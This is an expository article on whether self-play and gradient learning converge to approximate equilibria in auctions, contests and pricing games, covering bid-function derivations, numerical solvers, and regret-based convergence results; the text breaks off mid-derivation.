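# Whether self-play learning converges to approximate equilibrium, and how that differs from computational complexity

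## The games, approximate equilibrium and self-play

Self-play trains a learning algorithm by having it play a game against copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess, poker and video games among the places where it has produced play beyond human expertise. Economists and computer scientists now also use it on auctions, contests and price competition to look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player would gain by being the only one to switch. They want equilibria because economic theory uses them to predict prices, revenues and who ends up with the goods. A program can play very well without being near an equilibrium, so the success of self-play in board games is little evidence that it finds one. One small auction can illustrate most of the definitions needed to ask precisely whether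 self-play converges to an approximate equilibrium.

### A first-price auction with two bidders

Two bidders compete for one object. Each has a private value $v$ for it, which nature (game theorists' term for chance) draws independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. Each bidder knows their own value but only the distribution of the other's. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. A bidder who wins with a bid $b$ gains $v-b$, and the loser gains nothing.

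A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit when it wins. The best bid depends on what the opponent would bid at every value the opponent might have. So we study whole strategies, which are functions from values to bids. In auctions, a strategy is also called a bid function.

Suppose the opponent always bids half their value. Their bids then spread evenly over $[0,\tfrac12]$, and a bid $b$ in that range wins whenever the opponent's value lies below $2b$, which happens with probability $2b$. The expected payoff is

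$$2b\,(v-b) = 2vb - 2b^2 .$$

Its derivative in $b$ is $2v-4b$, which is zero at $b=v/2$. Bidding above $\tfrac12$ cannot help, since a bid of $\tfrac12$ already wins with probability 1. So bidding half one's value is the best reply to an opponent who does the same, and by symmetry this holds for both bidders. The best reply has an expected payoff of $v^2/2$, which averages to $1/6$ over values from 0 to 1, so each bidder expects to earn $1/6$ before learning their value.

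This is the standard classroom calculation. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham warn in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that it only confirms a rule someone has already guessed and does not show how to find one. With $n$ bidders, the same kind of check works for the rule $\frac{n-1}{n}v$, as in Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025).

### Equilibrium and approximate equilibrium

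A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the games here, players hold private information drawn from known distributions, so the equilibrium is called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Let $U_i(\beta_i,\beta_{-i})$ be player $i$'s expected payoff, averaged over everyone's private information, when $i$ uses strategy $\beta_i$ and the others use $\beta_{-i}$. The strategies $\beta^*$ form an equilibrium if $U_i(\beta^*_i,\beta^*_{-i}) \ge U_i(\beta_i,\beta^*_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $\beta_i$.

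Learning algorithms never land exactly on such a point, so the working notion is looser. In an epsilon-equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. The matching measure for a single player is the utility loss, the expected payoff the player forgoes by not playing a best response to what the others are currently doing:

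$$\ell_i(\beta_i,\beta_{-i}) = \sup_{\beta_i'} U_i(\beta_i',\beta_{-i}) - U_i(\beta_i,\beta_{-i}).$$

A set of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium exactly when every player's utility loss is at most $\varepsilon$.

A bidder who bids $0.6v$ against the equilibrium opponent loses about $0.013$ in expected utility, roughly 8 per cent of the $1/6$ that the equilibrium bid would earn. For values up to $5/6$, the bid stays below $\tfrac12$ and the payoff is $2(0.6v)(0.4v)=0.48v^2$ instead of $0.5v^2$, a loss of $0.02v^2$. Above $5/6$, the bidder wins for certain but pays more than the $\tfrac12$ needed to do so. The payoff is then $0.4v$ and the loss is $v^2/2-0.4v$, which reaches $0.1$ at $v=1$. Averaged over all values, the first range contributes about $0.004$ to the loss and the second about $0.009$.

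If the bidder instead errs by the same amount in the other direction and bids $0.4v$, the bid never exceeds $\tfrac12$, so the loss is $0.02v^2$ at every value and averages about $0.007$. The two rules are equally far from equilibrium at every value, but bidders using them lose quite different amounts. Closeness in strategy and closeness in payoff are therefore separate measures, and neither can replace the other without further argument.

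Part of the reason is that payoffs are flat near the best bid. For bids up to $\tfrac12$, the loss in expected payoff at value $v$ is $2(b-v/2)^2$, so a bid that is off by $0.01$ lowers the expected payoff by $0.0002$. Experimental economists met this problem long before anyone trained neural networks to bid. Laboratory subjects seemed to deviate from the equilibrium bids, but Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that it is more natural to measure deviations in expected payoff. Harrison concluded that, by this measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium models.

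In other games the gap can be much wider. Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price. Each earns 1 if both go high and 0 if both go low. If they choose differently, the low-price firm earns $1.001$ and the high-price firm $-0.001$. Each firm earns $0.001$ more by going low, whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go low. Yet both going high is an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon=0.001$, even though each firm is choosing the opposite of its equilibrium price. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) cautions that an epsilon-equilibrium need not have any exact equilibrium near it.

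Utility loss also depends on the opponent's strategy. If both bidders in the auction use $0.6v$, the best reply is still $v/2$, but each bidder loses only about $0.006$ by not playing it, less than half the loss from bidding $0.6v$ against the equilibrium opponent. A strategy's distance from a best response is therefore defined only when the other strategies are fixed.

### Games with several stages

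Most of the games of interest have more than one round of decisions. The usual formal setting comes from Myerson and Reny (2020), *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*. Play runs through a finite sequence of dates. At each date, every player receives a private signal about what has happened so far, and then all players choose actions simultaneously, while nature makes a random draw whose odds may depend on the history. Players have perfect recall, meaning they remember their own earlier signals and actions. After the last date, each player receives a payoff that can depend on everything that happened. A strategy specifies an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every signal at every date. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, adopt this definition and call the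 game a continuous multi-stage game when signals and actions come from intervals instead of finite lists.

In a sequential auction, for example, three bidders want one object each, and a seller offers two identical objects one after the other, each by a first-price auction. The winner of the first auction leaves, and the seller announces the price before the second begins. A strategy has one rule that sets the first bid from the bidder's value, and another that sets the second bid from the value, the first bid and the announced price. With uniform values there is a known symmetric equilibrium, which Pieroth and colleagues take from Krishna's auction theory textbook. In it, a bidder with value $v$ bids $v/3$ for the first object and $v/2$ for the second. The equilibrium bid in a single auction with three bidders would be $2v/3$. Bidders bid less in the first round of the sequential auction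 because they can still win the second object if they lose.

This game has low-dimensional actions, since a bidder names one number per stage. By contrast, a bidder who could bid separately on every combination of ten different objects would have to name 1,023 numbers at once. The game also has few stages, which limits the size of the rules the players must find, because each extra stage adds to the history that later decisions can respond to. Even in the smallest case, the rules are infinite-dimensional, since a bid function assigns a bid to each of infinitely many values.

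Replacing each interval with a grid removes that infinity, but Myerson and Reny give an example where studying the resulting finite game fails however fine the grid. Nature picks the number 1 with probability $1/4$ or 2 with probability $3/4$. Player 1, without seeing the pick, chooses $x$ in $[0,1]$. Player 2 observes $x$ if nature picked 1 and $x^2$ if nature picked 2, then guesses the pick. Player 2 earns 1 for a correct guess, and player 1 earns 1 whenever player 2 guesses 1.

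On a grid, player 1 can choose the largest grid point below 1. The only grid point whose square is at least that large is 1 itself, so player 2 infers that nature picked 1 and guesses 1. Player 1 earns $1/4$ on average. On the full interval, player 1 could switch to the square root of that point, which would fool player 2 in the three-quarters of cases where nature picked 2. The grid equilibrium is therefore not even an approximate equilibrium of the continuous game, in which player 1 earns 0 in every Nash equilibrium. An auction is a different sort of game, but the example shows why a solution on a grid needs a separate argument before it counts as a solution of the original game.

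### Self-play and the gradient update

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games* (2024) distinguishes two uses of the word "self-play". In algorithm self-play, all players run the same learning algorithm but may hold different strategies. In policy self-play, a single strategy trains against itself, as in TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of the early 1990s. Policy self-play is faster because every player's experience trains the same strategy, but it requires the players to have symmetrical roles. For auctions, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener, 2026) uses the term "symmetric self-play" when all players share one strategy and one update.

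The basic update is the same in both. Describe player $i$'s strategy by a list of parameters $\theta_i$, for instance the weights of a neural network that takes in a signal and puts out a bid. In round $r$ every player moves its parameters a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises its own expected payoff most steeply:

$$\theta_i^{r+1} = \theta_i^r + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i} U_i(\theta_i^r,\theta_{-i}^r).$$

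In practice the players estimate the gradient from the payoffs of many simulated games.

The running example has a one-parameter version in which each bidder bids $c$ times their value and learns only the slope $c$. If bidder 1 uses slope $c_1$ and bidder 2 uses a slope $c_2$ at least as large, bidder 1's expected payoff is $c_1(1-c_1)/(3c_2)$, and its gradient in $c_1$ is $(1-2c_1)/(3c_2)$. This gradient is negative when $c_1$ is above $\tfrac12$ and positive when it is below. If both bidders start at $0.6$ with step size $0.3$, their common slope goes to $0.567$, then $0.543$, then $0.527$, approaching $\tfrac12$.

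Both bidders change together here, but each gradient is computed with the rival's slope held fixed, even when the two share one set of parameters. If the update instead raised their joint payoff, it would push $c$ down to zero, because two bidders with a common slope earn $(1-c)/3$ each. Both would then bid nothing, which would be collusion, and either could profit by deviating.

Without the restriction to straight lines, each value gets its own bid and its own gradient. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener work this out for a common bid function, again with two bidders and uniform values. If $\alpha_k$ is the bid function in round $k$ and $\alpha_k'$ its slope, the bid at value $v$ moves by the step size $h$ times the gradient at that value:

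$$\alpha_{k+1}(v)-\alpha_k(v) = h\left(\frac{v-\alpha_k(v)}{\alpha_k'(v)} - v\right).$$

The term $-v$ is the cost of bidding slightly more, because the bidder wins with probability $v$ and pays the extra whenever it wins. The fraction is the benefit, which is the profit from winning, $v-\alpha_k(v)$, times the extra chance of winning. That extra chance is large when the rival's bid function is flat, because a small raise then beats the rival at many more of its possible values. At $\alpha(v)=v/2$ the two terms cancel for every $v$, so neither bidder changes its bid.

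For each bidder, the rival is part of the environment, and the rival keeps changing. A bidder who keeps bidding $v/2$ earns $0.167$ on average while the rival also bids $v/2$, but $0.139$ once the rival switches to $0.6v$. These update rules come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that has convergence guarantees for a single learner in a stationary environment, one whose rules stay the same over time. With several learners the environment is no longer stationary, as Pieroth and colleagues stress when they call the convergence they observe "remarkable".

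In the slope example, the rival's changing strategy causes no problem, because $v/2$ remains the best reply to any slope above $\tfrac12$. In other games, the best reply changes whenever the rival's strategy does, and the players' strategies can cycle. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), strategies do not always converge even with two players, two actions each and arbitrarily small gradient steps, but when they do, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

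### Formula, computation and learning

Three questions about equilibrium in such games are easily confused. The first is whether anyone has derived a formula for the equilibrium, as Vickrey did for the simple first-price auction in 1961. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, note that explicit bid functions exist only for very restricted models. The answer depends on what mathematicians have worked out for a particular model, so it can change when someone finds a new derivation.

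Another question is whether some algorithm can compute an equilibrium quickly for every game in a large class, including those on which it runs slowest. This is a question of worst-case complexity, which describes the class as a whole, so no single auction is hard or easy in this sense.

The last question is whether a given learning rule, from a given starting point in a given game, gets near an equilibrium, either with its current strategies or only with their average over the rounds. Pieroth and colleagues call the complexity question "distinct" from this learning question, and their experiments address only the learning question.

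## Why most of these games have no equilibrium formula

To find an equilibrium formula, economists write down the condition that no bidder gains by bidding slightly more or less, turn it into a differential equation for the bid function, and try to solve the equation. This works for the simple first-price auction but stops working after fairly small changes to the model.

### Deriving the bid function

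Suppose $n$ bidders draw their values independently from one distribution on $[0,1]$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that a value lies below $x$. All rivals use the same increasing bid function $\beta$. A bidder who bids $b$ then beats every rival whose value is below $\beta^{-1}(b)$, the value at which $\beta$ prescribes the bid $b$. Write $G(x)=F(x)^{n-1}$ for the probability that all $n-1$ rivals have values below $x$, and $g$ for the derivative of $G$. A bidder with value $v$ expects to earn $(v-b)\,G(\beta^{-1}(b))$, and at the best bid the derivative of this is zero:

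$$(v-b)\,\frac{g(\beta^{-1}(b))}{\beta'(\beta^{-1}(b))} = G(\beta^{-1}(b)).$$

As in the gradient update, the gain from a slightly higher bid balances its cost. In a symmetric equilibrium this bidder uses $\beta$ too, so $b=\beta(v)$ and $\beta^{-1}(b)$ is just $v$. Rearranging gives

$$G(v)\,\beta'(v) + g(v)\,\beta(v) = v\,g(v).$$

The left side is now the derivative of $G(v)\beta(v)$, so integrating from 0 solves the equation:

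$$\beta(v) = \frac{1}{G(v)}\int_0^v y\,g(y)\,dy .$$

Each bidder bids the average of the highest rival value, given that this value is below their own. With two bidders whose values are uniform on $[0,1]$, $G(v)=v$ and $g(v)=1$, so the integral $\int_0^v x\,g(x)\,dx$ is $v^2/2$, and dividing it by $G(v)$ gives a bid of $v/2$.

A zero derivative does not guarantee a maximum, so we also check the derivative's sign. A bidder with value $v$ who bids as if their value were $z$ earns $vG(z)-\int_0^z y\,g(y)\,dy$. The derivative in $z$ is $(v-z)\,g(z)$, which is positive for $z$ below $v$ and negative for $z$ above $v$, so the bidder does best by bidding according to their true value.

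Two things made the equation easy. Symmetry left a single unknown function, and that function entered linearly.

### Several units, one after another

Krishna's textbook extends the method to $T$ identical units, which a seller offers one at a time to $N>T$ bidders with uniform values who want one unit each. As Pieroth and colleagues restate the result, the equilibrium bid at stage $t$ is

$$\frac{N-T}{N-t+1}\,v \quad\text{(first-price)},\qquad \frac{N-T}{N-t}\,v \quad\text{(second-price)},$$

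where under second-price rules the winner pays the second-highest bid.

The earlier example had three bidders and two units, with first-price bids of $v/3$ and then $v/2$. One can derive these bids by working backwards. The announced first price is a third of the first winner's value $x$, so both remaining bidders can work out $x$ and know that the other's value is uniform on $[0,x]$. That changes the probability of winning from $y$ to $y/x$, but the constant $x$ cancels from the equation, so the bid is still $v/2$.

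In the first sale, bidders allow for their second chance. Raising the first bid slightly only matters when the strongest rival has almost the same value $v$. A bidder who loses in that case goes on to face a rival with a lower value, wins with a bid of $v/2$, and earns $v/2$. Winning the first unit is therefore worth only the other $v/2$. Putting $y/2$ in place of $y$ in the formula, with $G(v)=v^2$, gives

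$$\frac{1}{v^2}\int_0^v \frac{y}{2}\cdot 2y\,dy = \frac{v}{3}.$$

The expected price is the same in both sales. Three uniform values average $3/4$, $1/2$ and $1/4$ from highest to lowest. The highest bidder wins the first unit and pays $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac14$ on average, and the middle one wins the second and pays $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The expected second price also equals the first price once that price is public. If the first winner had value $x$ and paid $x/3$, the higher of the two remaining values averages $2x/3$, so the next price averages $x/3$ and nobody can expect a lower price by waiting.

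### What happens without each assumption

The first assumption to drop is that everyone's value comes from the same distribution. It now helps to work with inverse bid functions, where $v_i(b)$ is the value at which bidder $i$ bids $b$. For two bidders, the first-order condition of bidder 1 is

$$(v_1(b)-b)\,F_2'(v_2(b))\,v_2'(b) = F_2(v_2(b)),$$

and bidder 2's condition is the same with the indices swapped. Each equation multiplies one unknown function by the derivative of the other, so the system is coupled and non-linear. Its boundaries are awkward too. At a bid of zero both values are zero, and solving for the slope there gives $0/0$. At the top, both bidders must reach their highest value at the same bid, since neither would pay more than it takes to beat the other for certain, but that common top bid is itself unknown. Fibich, Gavious and Solan (2012), in *The averaging principle*,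 set this system beside the symmetric equation and call the asymmetric case "poorly understood".

*Numerical Analysis of Asymmetric First Price Auctions* (Marshall, Meurer and colleagues, 1994) gives an example of the difficulty. One bidder is a two-member cartel whose value is the higher of two uniform draws, and the other bidder's value is a single uniform draw. A simple straight-line solution, in which the cartel bids $v/2$ and the single bidder bids $2v/3$, satisfies both equations and correctly starts at zero. But the top bids are then $1/2$ and $2/3$, so the single bidder overpays at high values and this is not an equilibrium. The true bid functions start out along these lines, then bend away to reach the same top bid. Marshall and colleagues could calculate that top bid exactly but not the bid functions.

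Some asymmetric auctions do have formulas. Vickrey, and later Kaplan and Zamir, solved auctions with two bidders whose values are uniform over different intervals (Hubbard and Kirkegaard, 2015, *Asymmetric Auctions with More Than Two Bidders*). When there are more than two bidders, they may not even share the same top bid. Hubbard and Kirkegaard imagine two art students bidding against two billionaires. The billionaires worry about each other and hardly at all about the students. With three strong and two weak bidders and uniform values starting at zero, the two groups have different top bids once the strong bidders' range is 8.11 per cent longer than the weak bidders'.

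Interdependent values complicate the derivation in a different way. If values are correlated, a bidder with a high value should expect rivals with high values, so the probability $G$ depends on the bidder's own value as well as on the bid. With symmetric bidders the equation is still linear, and Milgrom and Weber solved it in 1982 for affiliated values, where a higher value for one bidder makes higher values for the others more likely. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues note in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) that such closed forms exist only for symmetric settings. Pieroth and colleagues know of no explicit formula for even a single-stage contest with interdependent values. Mezzetti, who studied risk aversion in sequential auctions, wrote that affiliation "is not very tractable".

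Risk aversion replaces the profit $v-b$ by a utility $u(v-b)$ that rises ever more slowly. The symmetric first-order condition becomes

$$\beta'(v) = \frac{u(v-\beta(v))}{u'(v-\beta(v))}\cdot\frac{g(v)}{G(v)},$$

which is non-linear for most choices of $u$. Power utility, $u(x)=x^a$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, is an exception, because the first fraction is then $(v-\beta(v))/a$ and the equation is linear again. Two uniform bidders bid $v/(1+a)$, for example $2v/3$ when $a=\tfrac12$. Exponential utility also has a solution, since the equation becomes linear in $e^{\rho\beta(v)}$, where $\rho$ measures the degree of risk aversion. So risk aversion alone need not be fatal, but it combines badly with other complications. Marshall and colleagues point out that two uniform bidders with different powers $a$ face exactly the equations of two cartels. If one bidder is risk-neutral and the other has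 $a=\tfrac12$, the equations are those of the cartel example above, for which there is no explicit solution.

Identical bidders may also use different strategies in equilibrium. In one equilibrium of a second-price auction for a single object, one bidder always bids the highest possible value and everyone else bids zero. Setting $\beta^{-1}(b)=v$ assumes that all bidders use the same strategy, so the resulting formula doesn't show whether asymmetric equilibria exist. Katzman (1999) derived an asymmetric equilibrium for identical bidders who want several units. For the two-stage second-price auction above, Pieroth and colleagues found no asymmetric equilibrium in the literature, although their learning algorithms settled near one.

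The last complication is that early actions can reveal private information. This didn't matter in the sequential auction, where $x$ cancelled, but it does in a contest that Zhang analysed in 2008. Four contestants compete in two pairs, and everyone pays their bid. The two winners meet in a final, where each one's chance of winning is their share of the total bids. If the organiser publishes the finalists' values, a finalist with value $v$ facing one with value $w$ bids $v^2w/(v+w)^2$. If the organiser publishes the first-round bids instead, each first bid also affects what the next opponent believes, and the first-round formula needs an extra term for this signalling. Zhang left the general solution as integrals. Pieroth and colleagues worked them out for values uniform on $[1,1.5]$, and the result is still several lines long, with logarithms and fourth powers. They know of no formula when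 two of the four contestants draw their values from $[1,2]$.

Price competition with a leader is easier to solve. The leader posts a price $p$, and the follower, after seeing it, takes the market if its own cost is below $p$. The leader therefore maximises $(p-c)\,Q(p)\,(1-F(p))$, where $c$ is its cost, $Q$ is demand and $F$ is now the distribution of the follower's cost. This is an ordinary maximisation with no differential equation. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum (2009) solved it, but their solution gives the cost as a function of the price, so Pieroth and colleagues had to invert it numerically. If the firms' costs are interdependent, the follower can learn about its own cost from the leader's price, and Pieroth and colleagues again know of no formula.

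### Solving the equations numerically

Without a formula, economists can still try to solve the differential equations on a computer. In backward shooting, the standard method for asymmetric first-price auctions, they guess the common top bid, follow the equations down towards zero, and adjust the guess until the solution ends where it should. Marshall and colleagues used this method because when they worked upwards from zero, the computer kept following the false straight-line solution. The downward solution, however, explodes near zero whenever the guess is slightly too high.

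Fibich and Gavish (2011), in *Numerical simulations of asymmetric first-price auctions*, showed that this instability is inherent in backward shooting, so a better backward solver cannot remove it, and that it gets worse with more bidders. Their follow-up, *Asymmetric first-price auctions* (2012), explains why. In suitable coordinates, the point where the bid is zero is a saddle, which solutions can approach only along special directions, so small errors grow as the solver moves down toward it.

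The 2011 paper proposed a boundary-value method that remains stable for any number of bidders, although papers on equilibrium learning often cite its results as a sign that numerical methods are unreliable. Fibich and Gavish used the method on auctions with hundreds of bidders. Gavish's *Codes for asymmetric first-price auctions* offers programs for two and three bidders whose error can be as small as the computer's precision allows. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021) adapts the method to firms that differ in both cost and risk aversion, and Hubbard and Kirkegaard built a solver for auctions in which the top bids differ. *Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* avoids the differential equations by constructing equilibria of games with finitely many bids. It proves that these converge to the continuous equilibrium, provided the maximum bid is known.

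For a single object with independent private values, the lack of a formula is now mostly an inconvenience. But these solvers are all for one-stage auctions. Pieroth and colleagues report that most multi-stage games with continuous signals have neither formulas nor numerical techniques.

### Whether there is an equilibrium to find

Some of these games also lack a formula because they have no equilibrium. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (Shen, Wang and Zuo, 2019) repeats an example from Maskin and Riley. Buyer 1 has value 1 or 2 with equal probability, buyer 2 always has value 1, nobody bids above their value, and a coin flip breaks ties. If buyer 2 bids 1, buyer 1 with value 2 wants to bid just above 1, but there is no smallest such bid, and a bid of exactly 1 wins only half the time. If buyer 2 sometimes bids less than 1, the buyers have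 reason to outbid each other at the lowest bids, so that is not stable either. Giving ties to the buyer with the higher value restores an equilibrium. Even with the coin flip, there is an approximate equilibrium in which buyer 1 with value 2 bids slightly more than 1.

According to Bichler and colleagues, the standard first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions with continuous values have equilibria if bidders may randomise, but there is no complete theory for continuous auction games in general. They also mention auction models from Jackson and co-authors (2002) that have no equilibrium in continuous form but do have one on a grid.

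Games with several stages also raise a question of definition. A Nash equilibrium may rest on an empty threat, such as a follower threatening to sell at a loss if the leader picks the wrong price, which the follower never has to carry out. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring sensible play after every history, given sensible beliefs about the others' private information. With continuous signals, any particular signal typically has probability zero, so the usual rule for updating beliefs does not directly apply. Theorists still disagree about the right definition, so Pieroth and colleagues look only for Nash equilibria.

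### A missing formula and the other two questions

None of this shows that equilibria are hard to compute. The best evidence is *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which covers symmetric auctions where bidders choose from a finite list of bids, as in real auctions with whole cents. These auctions have no general formula for the equilibrium, and the classic existence proofs give no method for finding it.

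The equilibrium bid function is a staircase, so the algorithm only has to find the values at which the bid jumps to the next step. Given the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value, it can calculate the jumps one by one from the top. If the guess for that payoff is wrong, the staircase ends in the wrong place at the bottom. The algorithm finds the payoff by repeatedly halving the range of possible guesses, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy $1/\varepsilon$.

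The classic formula is available when bids are continuous, but that version can take more work to solve than the one without a formula. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ if it can learn about the value distribution only by querying $F(x)$ one point at a time. The formula contains an integral over the whole distribution, and approximating it takes many points. For a given list of bids, the version without a formula needs a number of queries polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

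Learning does not depend on a formula either. The two bidders described earlier, who adjusted their slopes, needed only the gradients of their payoffs, which they could also follow in a model that nobody has solved. Conversely, Bichler and colleagues note that learning algorithms can cycle or diverge even in zero-sum games, whose equilibria are easy to compute. For researchers who study learning, a formula is mainly useful for checking results, because it lets them compare the learned bids directly to the equilibrium instead of having to estimate each player's utility loss.

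## What it means for learning to converge

Learning can fail to converge even in a game whose equilibrium is easy to find. One player picks a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ as small as possible, while the other picks $y$ to make it as large as possible. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. If $y$ is not zero, the first player can always do better by moving $x$ further in one direction, and the same goes for the second player if $x$ is not zero. So the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$.

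Suppose both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t .$$

Squaring and adding the two equations makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 steps the players are 1.64 times as far away as they started. They circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. Smaller steps slow the drift but never reverse it.

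The average of all the points they visit behaves differently. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds shows that the average of $x$ is $(y_T-y_0)/(\eta T)$ and the average of $y$ is $(x_0-x_T)/(\eta T)$. Players who start at $(1,0)$ are at about $(-1.41,-0.85)$ after 100 steps, but their average position is $(-0.08,0.24)$, much closer to zero. If they plan for $T$ rounds and set $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, their distance from the equilibrium never grows by more than a factor of 1.65, and the average ends up within $2.65/\sqrt T$ of it. (With $\eta$ fixed at 0.1 and no end to the game, even the average eventually runs away.)

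### Several claims in one word

Whether self-play converges depends on what we track. Last-iterate convergence means that the current strategies approach an equilibrium, while time-average convergence means that only their average over all rounds does. The distinction matters in practice because the product of a self-play run is usually the final network weights. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average strategies represented by neural networks.

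Play can also approach the set of equilibria without approaching any single equilibrium. Two friends each choose café A or café B, and each earns 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. Suppose they both go to A for one day, B for the next two, A for the next four, and so on, doubling the length of each stay. They play an exact equilibrium every day, but the share of days spent at A keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

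If the friends learn by small gradient steps in the same game, the result depends on where they start. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of choosing A. The first friend's expected payoff is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, whose gradient in $p$ is $2q-1$, and the second friend's gradient is $2p-1$. Both end up at A if $p+q$ starts above 1 and at B if it starts below 1. They reach the third equilibrium, in which both toss a fair coin, only if $p+q$ starts at exactly 1. A proof that learning converges from points near an equilibrium is therefore of limited use to someone who starts from random network weights.

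Players' average payoffs can match the equilibrium payoffs even when the strategies they play are not close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players take turns switching to a best reply, play cycles through heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails and tails-heads. Both players average 0, their equilibrium payoff, but in every round the loser could have gained 2 by switching. Bai, Jin and Yu found a similar problem in zero-sum games with several steps. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, they proved that the error in their algorithm's estimates of the equilibrium payoff shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ games, but noted that the strategies it played along the way need not be close to equilibrium. To get strategies with that guarantee, they had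 to build them from stored copies of earlier ones.

Economists sometimes care only about outcomes such as revenue. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) studies repeated auctions with whole-number bids and fixed bidder values. If the two bidders with the highest values learn by gradient ascent and nobody bids above their value, time-averaged revenue is at least the second-highest value minus 2. When the top two values are 10 and 6, it converges to 6 and the bidder with value 10 almost always wins. The theorem does not establish whether the bids themselves converge.

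Convergence also involves how close learning gets to equilibrium and how fast. In the two-bidder auction with uniform values, a bidder with value 0.5 should bid 0.25 against a rival who bids half their value. If bids must be multiples of 0.1, the best available bids are 0.2 and 0.3, each of which lowers the expected payoff by 0.005, so learning can bring the bidder only within some $\varepsilon$ of the right bid. A gap that shrinks like $1/\ln T$ goes to zero but falls below 0.01 only after about $10^{43}$ rounds, while one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

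### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

The most general positive result uses the notion of regret. A player's external regret after $T$ rounds is how much more they would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, with everyone else's play unchanged:

$$R_i(T)=\max_{a'}\sum_{t=1}^T u_i(a',a_{-i}^t)-\sum_{t=1}^T u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t).$$

Here $a_i^t$ is player $i$'s action in round $t$, and $a_{-i}^t$ is the other players' actions in that round. A learning rule is no-regret if $R_i(T)/T$ shrinks to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the others do.

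Simple rules of this kind exist. In multiplicative weights, the player gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that with $k$ actions, payoffs between 0 and $h$, and a suitable learning rate, the average regret after $n$ rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. For 100 possible bids and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is about 0.043 after 10,000 rounds. The player has to randomize because an adversary facing a deterministic rule could always give 0 to the action the rule picks and 1 to all the others. The player would then earn nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum.

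What no-regret players reach together is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution $\sigma$ over everyone's actions such that no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action:

$$\mathbb E_{\sigma}[u_i(a)]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\sigma}[u_i(a',a_{-i})]\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a'.$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\sigma_T$ be the record of play, so that drawing from $\sigma_T$ means picking one of the $T$ past rounds at random. Under $\sigma_T$, the gain from committing to $a'$ is

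$$\frac1T\left[\sum_{t} u_i(a',a_{-i}^t)-\sum_{t} u_i(a^t)\right]\le\frac{R_i(T)}{T}.$$

If every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a fixed action. As regret vanishes, $\sigma_T$ converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, at least when the action sets are finite.

This holds in every such game and from every starting point, with a known rate of convergence. But the guarantee covers only time averages, and they converge to a set that can be large. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, recall an example in which a coarse correlated equilibrium puts all its probability on actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

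### Why averages give Nash equilibrium only in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game we can go further. Let player 1 choose a mixed strategy (a probability distribution over actions) $x$ to maximise $u(x,y)$, and player 2 choose $y$ to minimise it. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their average strategies. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so the average payoff of a fixed $x'$ over all rounds equals $u(x',\bar y)$. The two regrets, now computed from expected payoffs, are therefore

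$$\frac{R_1}{T}=\max_{x'}u(x',\bar y)-\frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t),\qquad \frac{R_2}{T}=\frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)-\min_{y'}u(\bar x,y').$$

When we add them, the sum over rounds cancels:

$$\max_{x'}u(x',\bar y)-\min_{y'}u(\bar x,y')=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}.$$

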